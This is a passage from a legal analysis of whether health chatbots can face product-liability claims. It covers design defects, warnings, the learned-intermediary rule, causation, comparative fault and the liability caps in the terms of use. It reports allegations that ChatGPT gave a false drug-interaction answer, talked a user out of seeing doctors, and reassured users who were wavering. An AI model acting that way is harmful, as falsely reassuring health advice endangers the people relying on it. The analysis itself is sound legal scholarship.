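Lawyers on each side describe the ruling differently. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, describes the core issue as whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product. Yet several of the design flaws Conway listed, such as the missing age check, were in the app around the model. On the defence side, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. That understates the ruling, which answered the question for design claims, though only at an early stage of the case. Ulmer,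 Phillips and Walton (2026), who are also from a firm that defends companies, are closer to the text in *USA Trends and Developments*. In their reading, the test in *Garcia* is whether particular features work like parts of an ordinary product. They warn their clients that a company may have to hand over its design records and test results even if it eventually wins on the law.

The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, wrote that such early victories might offer plaintiffs "false hope". He also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might destroy the AI industry. Congress could settle the question with the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products, but Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass. The European Union's product liability law already covers software.

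### Is a false medical sentence design or expression?

The answer in variant A of the verapamil case was a single false sentence. Lanphear identifies three ways in which courts have decided whether software is a product, and they lead to different results for that sentence:

| Approach | What the court asks | Likely result in variant A |
|---|---|---|
| Feature by feature | Does the feature at fault have a physical counterpart? | Probably a product, because a missing interaction check resembles a gap in a printed chart |
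| Whole platform | Did the company design the app, mass-market it and profit from it? | Product |
| Content or medium | Is the complaint about how the software works or about what it expressed? | Uncertain |

The second approach is the easiest for users to satisfy, but little legal authority supports it. Lanphear objects that books and newspapers would pass the same test. Her example, *T.V. v. Grindr*, was only a recommendation to a federal judge in Florida. According to a footnote in *Garcia*, the judge never adopted it because the parties ended the case first.

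The third approach, which Conway used in *Garcia*, gives developers their best argument. The user took the pills because they believed a statement. If the same statement had appeared in a book, the publisher would not have been strictly liable. A plaintiff can always describe a false statement as a flaw in the system that produced it, and if courts accept that, the protection for ideas and expression disappears. The court in *Winter* rejected a similar relabelling. The readers argued that the publisher should at least have warned them that the guide was unreliable, but the court refused to reimpose, as a duty to warn, a duty it had just rejected.

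In May 2026, Google asked a federal court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), the company argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability. A chatbot's answer depends on the question and the conversation before it, unlike a defect in a ladder, which is the same for everyone who climbs it.

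Users can reply that their complaint is about a step the system skipped before it produced the sentence. A system that answers questions about drug combinations without consulting an interaction database will make mistakes about many drugs, and engineers can fix that without taking a position on any idea. *Winter* also involved a human author, whom strict liability might have deterred from writing. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Garcia went further and argued that a chatbot expresses no ideas because it only predicts responses without understanding them. That argument is less helpful in a health case, because a reader can learn something from a sentence whether or not its source understands it, and the court in *Winter* also cared about the public's access to ideas.

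The database argument is stronger, but it requires more than one bad answer. If a user could show that the chatbot also got other well-documented drug combinations wrong, the claim would be about how the system handles drug questions. With only the verapamil transcript, the user would be suing over a single sentence and would probably lose under *Garcia*.

Scott Winters's case fits *Garcia* better because his complaint is mostly about a pattern that developed over nine months, and it cites specific product changes during that time. According to Tech Justice Law, a January 2025 update made ChatGPT use more emojis to mimic human writing. In April, OpenAI introduced a feature that gathers memories about a user from past chats without being asked. If Winters can connect these design choices to the advice to stay in his recliner, he will not have to argue that any one sentence was a defect.

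### When a design is defective

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the user must still prove a defect. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter from a law-school textbook, describes three kinds: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect affects particular units, like the pressure cooker with a hidden crack in its lid lock. Suppose a chatbot answers the verapamil question correctly 999 times out of 1,000. A court would probably treat the one wrong answer as a matter of design, because every user gets the same model and variation between answers is part of how the model works. The wrong answer does look a bit like the cracked cooker, though, and a plaintiff might want to call it a manufacturing defect so that no jury would have to weigh the merits of the design.

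Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs in California can use either test, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer-expectations test is only for products whose safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. For example, jurors can decide without expert testimony that a car should not explode at a red light.

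OpenAI would argue that few people know how safe a language model ought to be. The user could reply that the expectation here is simple: a chatbot that states flatly that two drugs do not interact should be right or admit that it has not checked. The evidence on trust is mixed, but few users in the Gallup survey strongly trusted AI health information, which suggests that many people already expect mistakes. A test based on consumer expectations therefore protects a product with a reputation for being unreliable. The same error becomes easier to call a defect as chatbots improve and people come to rely on them.

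The risk-utility test is a better fit for a technical dispute. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and whether it would make the product worse. Under section 2 of the Restatement, the plaintiff must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Some states are more lenient. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) reports that Minnesota does not require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design. California goes further and makes the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. In practice, a plaintiff in any state would want to offer the jury a safer design.

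The verapamil user could propose several:

| Alternative design | Effect in variant A | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction lookup: the system checks a database before it answers | Would probably have flagged the combination and the need to review the verapamil dose | Licence fees, slower answers, alerts about trivial interactions |
| Emergency check: the system screens messages for danger signs | None before the first dose, because the user had no symptoms yet | False alarms, and missed emergencies when users describe them vaguely |
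| Persistent warning: every answer about combining drugs ends with advice to ask a pharmacist | Might have led the user to a pharmacist, but would have left the false sentence in place | Users may learn to ignore it |

The lookup is by far the user's best candidate. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 20 million questions a year about drug combinations and that each lookup costs two cents, or $400,000 in total. Without the lookup, one question in a million leads to a $40,000 hospital stay, so 20 stays cost $800,000 in total. If the lookup prevents 15 of those stays, it saves $600,000 in hospital bills, which is more than it costs. A jury would also count the patients' pain and the risk of death. If the benefit were only half a cent per lookup, the lookup would cost more than it saved, but the developer would then have to explain why it could not check only the riskier drugs.

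An emergency check would help the plaintiffs in the real lawsuits more. Sam Nelson allegedly told ChatGPT that he felt sick after taking kratom and drinking, and Winters reported being too dizzy to stand. Winters cites OpenAI's existing copyright safeguards as proof that such a check was feasible, but the comparison is limited because software can match lyrics against a list of known songs, and there is no such list of the ways people describe a blood clot. Lanphear expects plaintiffs to rely on the ChatGPT Health triage study, as Winters does, but that study is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

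### Whether a disclaimer is an adequate warning

Even a product with a sound design can be defective if its warnings are inadequate. Developers publish warnings. OpenAI describes its health feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and includes a label on the ChatGPT screen to remind users that it can make mistakes.

The first of these is a poor warning for the verapamil user. It states what OpenAI intends but not what might happen to someone who relies on an answer. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together may not consider that diagnosis or treatment. The on-screen label is better because it mentions errors, but it is the same for questions about heart drugs and holidays. A more useful warning would have appeared next to the answer and been specific, such as "I have not checked a drug database, so ask a pharmacist before your first dose".

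The product also invites the use that the disclaimer disowns. A ladder with a sticker reading "not intended for climbing" would not impress a jury. Lanphear, although she writes for the defence, concedes that a disclaimer alone may not be enough for a product that reads medical records, analyses symptoms and suggests whether to seek care. She also observes that courts have been sceptical when a company blames users for relying on a product in the way its design encourages. The disclaimer is weaker still if the chatbot contradicts it during the conversation, for example by assuring a user that there is no need to ask anyone else. (Similar wording in the terms of use raises separate questions of contract law.)

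Developers can cite *Winter* in their defense, but its reasoning fits them less well than it fit the publisher, Putnam. The court held that Putnam did not have to warn readers that the guide might be wrong, because it could not know which warnings to give without investigating the contents, and it had no duty to investigate. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, whereas a developer trains the model that writes the answers, and OpenAI advertises physicians' work on its health features. A company that tests its system for medical errors has already done the investigation that the court declined to require of Putnam. The court also accepted that a publisher may take on such a burden, citing a case in which *Good Housekeeping* magazine had examined a product and given it a seal of approval.

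Winters also alleges that ChatGPT gradually stopped advising him to see a professional. If the evidence supports this, he can argue that a warning about his numb thigh does not cover a different symptom eight months later, and that the lack of later warnings suggested the danger had passed. OpenAI can point out that the label stayed on the screen throughout, and that he knew from the earlier messages that he should see a doctor.

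That second point could matter if Florida law applies, since Winters lives there. Judge Conway explained in *Garcia* that a Florida plaintiff who knew of a product's risks, or never read its warning, cannot blame the injury on a poor warning. Conway still let Garcia's claim continue, because Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of the dangers. Winters would need to show that he did not realize how wrong ChatGPT could be about his own symptoms.

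Even a good warning may not excuse a bad design. Under the Restatement's commentary, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so rather than leave users to rely on a warning. Telling users to ask a pharmacist would therefore not be enough to protect a developer that could have added the interaction lookup.

### The state-of-the-art defence

A developer can also argue that nobody could have done better at the time. Lanphear suggests that companies facing these claims point to their safety processes, their expert advisers and their red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Following industry standards is evidence, though not conclusive, that a product was not defective. In California, the defence is especially strong against a failure-to-warn claim. The state Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991)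 that a manufacturer is strictly liable only for failing to warn of risks that were known or knowable given the best scientific knowledge available when it distributed the product.

The defence would not help much in variant A. Pharmacies used software to check drug interactions long before chatbots existed, and researchers publicised this very error in 2023. The defence is more persuasive for emergencies that become apparent slowly from vague messages, as Winters's allegedly did. Tests of 2026 models still produce conflicting estimates of how often chatbots miss emergencies, and even physicians disagree about which cases are emergencies. OpenAI could fairly argue that nobody knew how to build a reliable check for GPT-4o in 2024.

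However, a court would first have to decide which date matters. The Restatement judges a product at the time of sale or distribution, which is easy to identify for a pressure cooker. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept changing it, and Winters was injured in July 2025. If each update, or each answer, counts as a new distribution, OpenAI's design and warnings would have to reflect what it knew or could have known by then.

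## The learned-intermediary rule when no doctor is involved

A failure-to-warn claim against OpenAI assumes that the company had to warn its users. Makers of prescription drugs usually do not have to warn patients, because under the learned-intermediary rule they meet their duty by warning the doctor, who then decides what the patient needs to hear. If a chatbot developer could use the same rule, it would hardly matter whether the label on the ChatGPT screen was good enough, because users would have no right to a warning.

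### The rule and the reasons for it

The standard modern statement of the rule is section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under it, a prescription drug or medical device is defective if its maker does not give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks. The maker must normally warn the doctors and other healthcare providers who can reduce the risks by acting on the warnings. But if it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in a position to do that, it must warn the patient.

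The rule has support in all fifty states, according to *Learned Intermediary* on Drug & Device Law, a defence lawyers' blog. California's Supreme Court reaffirmed it in 2024 in *Himes v. Somatics*, a medical-device case discussed in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026).

Courts give two main reasons for the learned-intermediary rule. The first is that the doctor knows the patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Wisdom, 1974), a federal appeals court reasoned that prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, so choosing one takes a judgment "bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The second is that the maker cannot easily reach the patient. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (O'Hern, 1999), from New Jersey's Supreme Court, recounts that pharmacists usually dispensed drugs from bulk containers, so a leaflet from the maker might never have reached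 the patient. Texas's Supreme Court relies only on the doctor's role. In *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton* (Green, 2012), it repeated its view that patients are better off hearing a warning from their own physician, even if the maker could deliver one.

Neither reason for the learned-intermediary rule applies to a consumer health chatbot. No doctor weighs the answer before the user reads it, and the developer can warn the user better than any drug maker could, since it can put a warning about verapamil in the same sentence as the advice about it.

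Even for drugs, the rule only changes who must receive the warning. A maker that gives the doctor a poor warning is still liable to the patient. The rule also doesn't excuse a defective design, which section 6 treats as a separate ground for liability. Even if a developer won on the rule, it would still have to defend its decision not to check a drug-interaction database.

The developer would probably try to recast that design claim as a complaint about warnings. A similar argument worked in *Centocor*, where the court applied the learned-intermediary rule to a patient's fraud claim because her underlying complaint was that the drugmaker had failed to disclose a side effect. The argument should fail if the user's proposed design was a database lookup, which would have changed the answer itself, but it might succeed if the only proposed design was a standing reminder to ask a pharmacist.

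### Vaccines and advertising

In May 1970, a nurse at a Texas county clinic gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of Wyeth's oral polio vaccine. About two weeks later she had polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. The nurse had read the warning that Wyeth packed with every vial, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on, and no doctor was present.

Her father won $200,000, and the appeals court upheld the award. Wyeth had to warn the parents or see that the health department did, because it knew or had reason to know that clinics like this one vaccinated everyone who came without anyone weighing the risks for each child. Judge Wisdom followed *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), in which another appeals court had overturned a verdict for Wyeth on similar grounds. LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* describes that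 case.

A chatbot developer is in much the same position as Wyeth. OpenAI publishes the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT and offers the product directly to them, so it can hardly claim to expect a doctor to review each answer. The vaccine cases also suggest that a company that licenses its model to a health start-up should warn the app's users itself or make sure that the start-up does.

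The exception for advertising is more controversial. *Perez* was about Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. According to the plaintiffs, Wyeth advertised it to women on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning that removal could cause pain and permanent scars. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can owe them a warning too. Drug makers spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so it was hard for them to argue that they couldn't reach patients.

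The court softened the rule by presuming that a warning was adequate if the maker had followed the FDA's advertising and labelling requirements. The maker of a general chatbot whose warnings the FDA has never reviewed would not get this presumption.

Texas declined to make an exception in *Centocor*. Patricia Hamilton, who had Crohn's disease, developed a lupus-like illness after infusions of the drug Remicade. She blamed the maker's video, which allegedly played down the risks. A trial court awarded her about $4.6 million, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed the award. She and her doctor had chosen the drug before she saw the video, which a nurse played after the first infusion had begun. The court did not decide how it would treat intentionally misleading advertising. It also noted that only West Virginia's highest court had followed *Perez*, while at least five other jurisdictions had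 refused to.

The disagreement between New Jersey and Texas matters less for chatbots than for prescription products. In both cases a doctor had prescribed the product, and the courts disagreed about whether advertising weakened the doctor's role enough to change the rule. The Texas court relied on the fact that patients cannot get a prescription drug without a doctor. Anyone can use ChatGPT without one, so even that reasoning gives a developer little support.

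### When the AI advises the patient

According to Etkin and Joralemon, the learned-intermediary rule may still protect an AI developer from failure-to-warn claims when the system gives prescribing advice to a clinician, for example by flagging a drug interaction in a hospital's records. They argue that the basis for this protection no longer exists when the system advises the patient directly.

This is persuasive, but it only removes a defence. The user still needs a viable claim, and a developer that lost on the learned-intermediary rule could still rely on *Winter*, the mushroom-guide case.

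An Illinois court recently extended the rule beyond prescription drugs to baby formula and reversed a multi-million-dollar verdict, as Drug & Device Law reports. Neonatologists had selected the formula for a premature newborn, and hospital staff fed it to the infant through a tube on their orders. The decision extends the rule to other products that doctors choose. It would not help an AI developer who cited it, because patients choose consumer AI systems for themselves.

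### Whether doctors can check an opaque system

Some scholars doubt that the rule should protect AI developers even when a doctor is involved. Etkin and Joralemon cite Tschider's *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025) for the concern that a physician cannot meaningfully mediate a system whose reasoning is hidden. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) explains that such "black-box" systems may be accurate, but it can be impossible to understand how they reach a result. Tschider warns that if courts defer to physicians' expertise and the FDA's oversight, patients injured by AI medical devices may go without fair compensation.

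Xu illustrates the problem with a hypothetical 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. A hospital's language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites guideline wording that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. Xu argues that the rule assumes the doctor can judge the product's risks, but here the developer is better placed to detect the failure.

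The example also shows the limits of the argument, because the doctor could check the dose against the label without understanding the model. The apixaban label recommends half that dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria (age, weight and kidney function), and this patient meets all three. The verapamil answer is just as easy to check against the Paxlovid label. An article in Innovations Magazine (2022) goes further, arguing that physicians are still better placed than patients to weigh the risks of AI devices. That is true, but it does not show that physicians can detect every error.

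Tschider's argument is more convincing where the doctor has nothing to compare the output with, or never sees it. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* gives the example of software that identifies normal scans so that no physician has to review them. The law firm warns that companies selling such tools could lose the learned-intermediary defence.

### The rule in harder cases

The learned-intermediary rule does not apply in variant A of the verapamil case, because no doctor is involved at any point. In variant B, the developer might claim that the doctor who prescribed the Paxlovid was an intermediary. But that doctor was an intermediary only for the drug, and did not recommend the chatbot, see its answer or receive a warning from its developer. The developer can still argue that the doctor should share the blame because failing to ask about verapamil contributed to the injury.

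Suppose instead that the chatbot says there is no interaction and adds "ask your doctor". The developer could argue that it has handed the decision to a professional, but the user can ignore the suggestion and take the leftover pills, whereas a patient who wants a prescription drug has to see a doctor. O'Hern cited research on drug advertisements which found that people often take "see your doctor" as reassurance that their condition is treatable, not as a signal to watch for a particular danger. If the chatbot had said that a doctor must review the verapamil dose before the first pill, the developer would have a good defence that it had warned the user, and would not need the learned-intermediary rule.

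The developer's position improves if the user shows the answer to a doctor, who says the combination is fine. A doctor who knows the patient has then made a decision, and the patient may have a malpractice claim against that doctor. Even so, the developer had no reason to expect this. Outside prescription drugs, Texas lets a maker rely on an intermediary only if the maker has reasonable assurance that the warning will reach the people at risk. The rule in Green comes from an earlier case about a man hit in the eye by a bottle cap. The maker of the capping machine could rely on the bottler only if the bottler was well trained, well warned and able to pass the warning on. A developer that neither trained nor warned the doctor would struggle to meet that test.

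A health product with a clinician on call is the hardest case, because the result depends on what the clinician does. If a clinician reviews every answer before the patient sees it, the developer can fairly invoke the rule. If the clinician only waits for patients to press a button, no one has assessed those who don't. In a hypothetical from Xu, a clinic's chatbot assesses suicide risk and passes only high-scoring patients to a clinician, and a patient it rates as low-risk dies by suicide. Here, a clinician is least likely to see the chatbot's most dangerous mistakes, which are the cases where it underestimates the risk.

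Doctronic can argue that its renewal pilot in Utah has a learned intermediary while a doctor approves each renewal in advance. That argument will fail for most patients once doctors check only a sample of renewals.

### Suing the drug maker

The patient in variant B might also consider suing Pfizer, which makes Paxlovid, because the chatbot contradicted the drug's label. The claim would almost certainly fail, because Pfizer warned doctors about the verapamil risk on the label and did not write the chatbot's answer. Variant A is a little less clear because no doctor prescribed the drug to that user. But the user took someone else's prescription, and when the law requires a prescription, a drug maker normally has little reason to expect that no doctor will be involved.

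Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* suggests that as AI systems diagnose conditions and recommend treatments, they may arguably become intermediaries between drug makers and patients. That could eventually weaken drug makers' protection under the rule. If an AI system renews verapamil and no doctor reviews the decision, a patient could argue that the manufacturer had reason to know nobody was reading its warnings on the patient's behalf. In Utah, the manufacturer could reply that a doctor wrote the original prescription, since Doctronic's system is not allowed to issue new ones.

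A drug maker would take on more risk by running a chatbot itself. If a chatbot on Pfizer's website told patients that verapamil was safe with Paxlovid, Pfizer would be making the false claim directly to them. New Jersey courts would probably treat that like the Norplant advertising. Texas courts might not, unless Pfizer had misled patients intentionally.

### Whether doctors must ask about AI advice

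Etkin and Joralemon think the more urgent issue is what doctors owe their patients. They argue that if courts conclude that doctors should expect patients to have received AI advice, a doctor who never asks about it may fall below the standard of care. That would be ordinary malpractice and would not depend on the learned-intermediary rule.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, already requires clinicians to find out everything a patient is taking, including supplements and herbal remedies. That covers a drug started on a chatbot's advice, but it may miss one the patient is considering, a prescribed medicine the patient has stopped, or a diagnosis the patient has already accepted. Etkin and Joralemon therefore propose a short intake question about whether the patient has used a chatbot for advice on medicines or symptoms. They also want doctors to evaluate that advice independently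 and record why they accepted or rejected it.

The cited evidence that patients won't volunteer the information is indirect. Patients mention herbal and similar remedies to their doctors only about a third of the time, often because nobody asks. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

One difficulty with the proposal is that the patient in variant B consulted the chatbot after seeing the doctor, so an intake question about chatbot use would have revealed nothing. A question about current medicines would have revealed the verapamil. The proposal would be more useful in a case like the woman with epilepsy's, if she saw a doctor while she was reducing her medication. But the doctor could protect her just as well by asking whether she had stopped or changed any medicines, without asking where the idea came from.

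The law also probably does not yet require doctors to ask patients about chatbot use, since malpractice depends on what a reasonable doctor would do. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that doctors can reasonably be expected to consider an AI capability once it is established, accessible and part of clinical practice. The paper is about tools for doctors, but the same test is sensible here. Asking about chatbots is easy, but it is not yet an established part of taking a patient's history.

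Courts may also hesitate to hold doctors responsible for other people's advice. In *Centocor*, the doctor who ran the infusion clinic knew that Remicade could cause the lupus-like illness and probably did not tell Hamilton. The court still held that he had no duty to warn her, because another doctor had prescribed the drug and the court did not want every provider second-guessing the prescriber. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot does not deserve the deference given to a colleague. But a duty to ask would give the patient another defendant and the developer someone else to blame, even though the doctor did not choose the chatbot and was not warned about it.

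## Proving causation and dividing fault with the user

An injured user must show that the chatbot's answer caused the injury, whichever tort claim they bring. Lanphear thinks causation may be a developer's strongest defence, because the developer can point to the user's existing illness, the other sources they consulted and their failure to see a doctor.

### Two questions about cause

The user must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness or the product's defect, which lawyers call but-for causation. The injury must also be a foreseeable result, so that companies do not pay for freak consequences. Foreseeability is easy to show in variant A of the verapamil case, since low blood pressure is a known danger of combining the drugs. The developer would probably have to pay for a wrist broken in the fall and for further harm from a mistake by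 the hospital that treated it, but it would not have to pay for burns if the hospital caught fire that night.

But-for causation is harder to prove. The user must show that they would not have been harmed if the chatbot had answered properly and told them to get the verapamil dose checked first. A user who would have ignored that advice and taken the pills anyway loses. The developer could also argue that a pharmacist would have approved a lower dose and that the user would still have collapsed. The chatbot does not have to be the only cause, though. In California, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and a harm can have several such factors.

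When the advice is to do something, such as take a drug, much of the evidence is physical. A pharmacologist can say whether the verapamil level in the user's blood explains the collapse better than COVID-19 does. When the advice is to stay at home, the plaintiff must show that they would otherwise have sought care, that a doctor would have found the problem and that treatment would have worked. If each step is 75% likely and the steps are independent, the chance of all three is only 42%, which is below the more-likely-than-not standard. Jurors seldom multiply the probabilities themselves, but a defence expert can show them the calculation.

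Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT gave him both kinds of advice. ArentFox Schiff writes that his physicians attributed the embolism to immobility "from following the chatbot's advice", but in the passages the complaint provides on this point, the doctors blame only the immobility, so Winters himself has to connect the immobility to ChatGPT's advice.

Both sides can use his history in arguing about the advice to wait. According to the complaint by Tech Justice Law, he fell ill in 2022, saw several doctors who largely dismissed his symptoms, and spent many hours researching them online before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI can argue that he already distrusted doctors. But he had kept making appointments, and he alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him that seeking care was unnecessary and might even kill him.

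### Delayed care and the loss of a chance

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a serious infection to rest at home. Prompt treatment would have given them an 80% chance of survival. By the time they reach hospital, the chance has fallen to 50%, and they die. Assume full damages for the death are $1 million.

Under the traditional all-or-nothing rule, the family must prove that the patient would probably have survived with prompt care. The patient's chance of survival with prompt care was 80%, so the family recovers the whole $1 million. Of 100 such patients, 20 would die with prompt care and 50 die with the delay, so the delay caused 30 of the 50 deaths, or 60%.

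The loss-of-a-chance rule treats the lost chance as the injury. The usual formula subtracts the later chance from the earlier one and multiplies the result by the full damages. If the chance fell by 30 percentage points and full damages are $1 million, the family gets $300,000.

This family is better off under the traditional rule. The newer rule helps patients who were probably going to die anyway:

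| Chance of survival | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 50% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Falls from 40% to 10% | $0 | $300,000 |

Neither rule produces the right total in the first row, which is $30 million for the 30 deaths that the delay caused. If all 50 families sue, the defendant pays $50 million under the all-or-nothing rule but only $15 million under the proportional rule, because the 50 survivors lost the same chance and get nothing.

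States use different rules. Massachusetts adopted the proportional rule in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), and Washington also allows claims for a lost chance. The Texas Supreme Court rejected such claims in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). Florida's Supreme Court and California's appeals courts also require proof that the patient would probably have done better, which matters to Winters, a Florida resident suing in California.

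Even in a state that accepts the rule, a chatbot user may be unable to use it. The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend the rule beyond malpractice in *Hardy v. Southwestern Bell* (1996), a suit against a phone company after a man had a heart attack and his wife could not get through to 911. A developer that gave falsely reassuring advice is closer to a doctor than a phone company is, but a user might first have to convince the court that the advice counts as malpractice.

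### Logs, existing illness and retired models

The conversation log is the best evidence of what the chatbot told the user, but it also records what the user knew, which the developer can use in its defense. In the case over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI argued that a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

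A chat log doesn't record what the user read elsewhere. If the verapamil user also read on a website that the drugs were safe together, the developer will argue that the user would have taken the pills without the chatbot. Search history and messages to relatives can help settle the question.

An existing illness does not excuse a defendant whose conduct made it worse. If the defendant's conduct causes a fainting spell, and the person's weak heart turns it into a cardiac arrest, that person can recover damages for the cardiac arrest. But the defendant pays only for the harm it added, so doctors have to separate that harm from what the illness would have caused anyway.

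Chatbots add a problem that drug cases do not have, because the same question can produce different answers. A surviving log shows what the user saw, but the variation matters when the log is missing or when the plaintiff wants to prove that a safer design would have prevented the error. Suppose an expert puts the verapamil question to the model 200 times and gets 30 wrong answers, then repeats the test with a drug-interaction lookup and gets only two. The lookup would have prevented 28 of the 30 errors, or 93%, so it would probably have prevented this one. If a different safeguard reduced the errors only to 20, the plaintiff would fail, because the error would probably have happened anyway.

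That experiment requires the original model with the same hidden instructions and, for Winters, the same stored memories about him. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so a plaintiff's expert would probably need a court order to test it. Winters has asked the court to have GPT-4o destroyed. If that happened too early, other plaintiffs would lose evidence they need. ArentFox Schiff advises developers to have procedures for preserving conversation logs and training data when litigation begins.

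### Comparative fault, assumption of risk and misuse

In most states, a jury divides responsibility by percentage and reduces the plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's share. California applies this comparative-fault rule no matter how large the plaintiff's share is, and extends it to strict product liability. Florida adopted a stricter version in 2023, under which a plaintiff more than 50% at fault recovers nothing, except in medical negligence cases. In Maryland, North Carolina and a few other places, almost any fault by the plaintiff defeats a negligence claim.

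Assumption of risk means the plaintiff knew of a danger and chose to face it. In California, this defeats a claim outright mainly for activities with inherent dangers, such as contact sports. Otherwise, it only increases the plaintiff's share of fault.

Misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen the use. In its filing in the Raine case, OpenAI blames Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. It is hard to argue that asking a health question is unforeseeable. OpenAI's ban on seeking tailored medical advice without a licensed professional does little to strengthen this defense, because the company said it had not changed how the model behaves, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

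These defences affect three kinds of user differently.

A user who ignored a doctor's clear advice will probably get a large share of the blame. If they had already decided to ignore the doctor before asking the chatbot, they may also fail to prove causation. The blame shifts towards the developer if the chatbot talked them into ignoring the doctor or, as David Rosenthal alleges, reassured them when they wavered.

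A user who asked about recreational drugs, as Sam Nelson did, knew that drugs are dangerous. But he allegedly asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would help because he did not know what that combination would do, and knowing that drugs are risky in general does not mean he accepted that particular risk. Some states are harsher on drug users. In *Orzel v. Scott Drug Co.* (1995), Michigan's Supreme Court barred a man from suing a pharmacy over an addiction to drugs he had obtained illegally. A California jury would more likely count the drug use towards Nelson's share of the fault, which would reduce his parents' damages.

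A user who followed a confident answer in good faith has done little wrong. A jury might assign the user some fault in variant A, for taking someone else's prescription medicine, and might assign none in variant B.

The next table assumes damages of $1 million and invents a share of fault for each user:

| User | Share of fault | California | Florida | Maryland (negligence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
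| Ignored a doctor | 60% | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Asked about recreational drugs | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Followed the answer in good faith | 10% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

In variant B, the jury would also assign the doctor a share of the fault. Suppose it assigns 50% to the developer, 40% to the doctor and 10% to the patient, who has $40,000 in hospital bills and $60,000 in damages for pain. Under California law, the patient can collect the bills, minus the patient's 10% share, from either defendant, but each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain. The developer could owe $36,000 for the bills and $30,000 for pain, and would have to pursue the doctor to recover part of the bills.

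### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, now California Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In variant A, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model came up with the sentence about verapamil on its own.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, objected that AB 316 might exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain (California Legislature, *AB 316*). A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer could therefore argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the error, which is close to saying that the model did something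 nobody expected.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that the committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and says that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The statute blocks an argument that developers might have tried later, but it does not help users prove causation, and OpenAI can still blame users as it did in the Raine case.

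### Liability caps in the terms of use

A developer can also try to limit its liability by contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026), an automated tracker, found no change as of October. Users agree that they rely on the chatbot's answers at their "sole risk". They also agree not to use an answer about a person to make medical decisions about that person. Read literally, this forbids the verapamil user from acting on any answer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add the company's usual disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment to the contract.

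The terms cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A free user with a $40,000 hospital bill could recover at most $100, and someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. OpenAI has cited its limited-liability clause in the Raine case, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.
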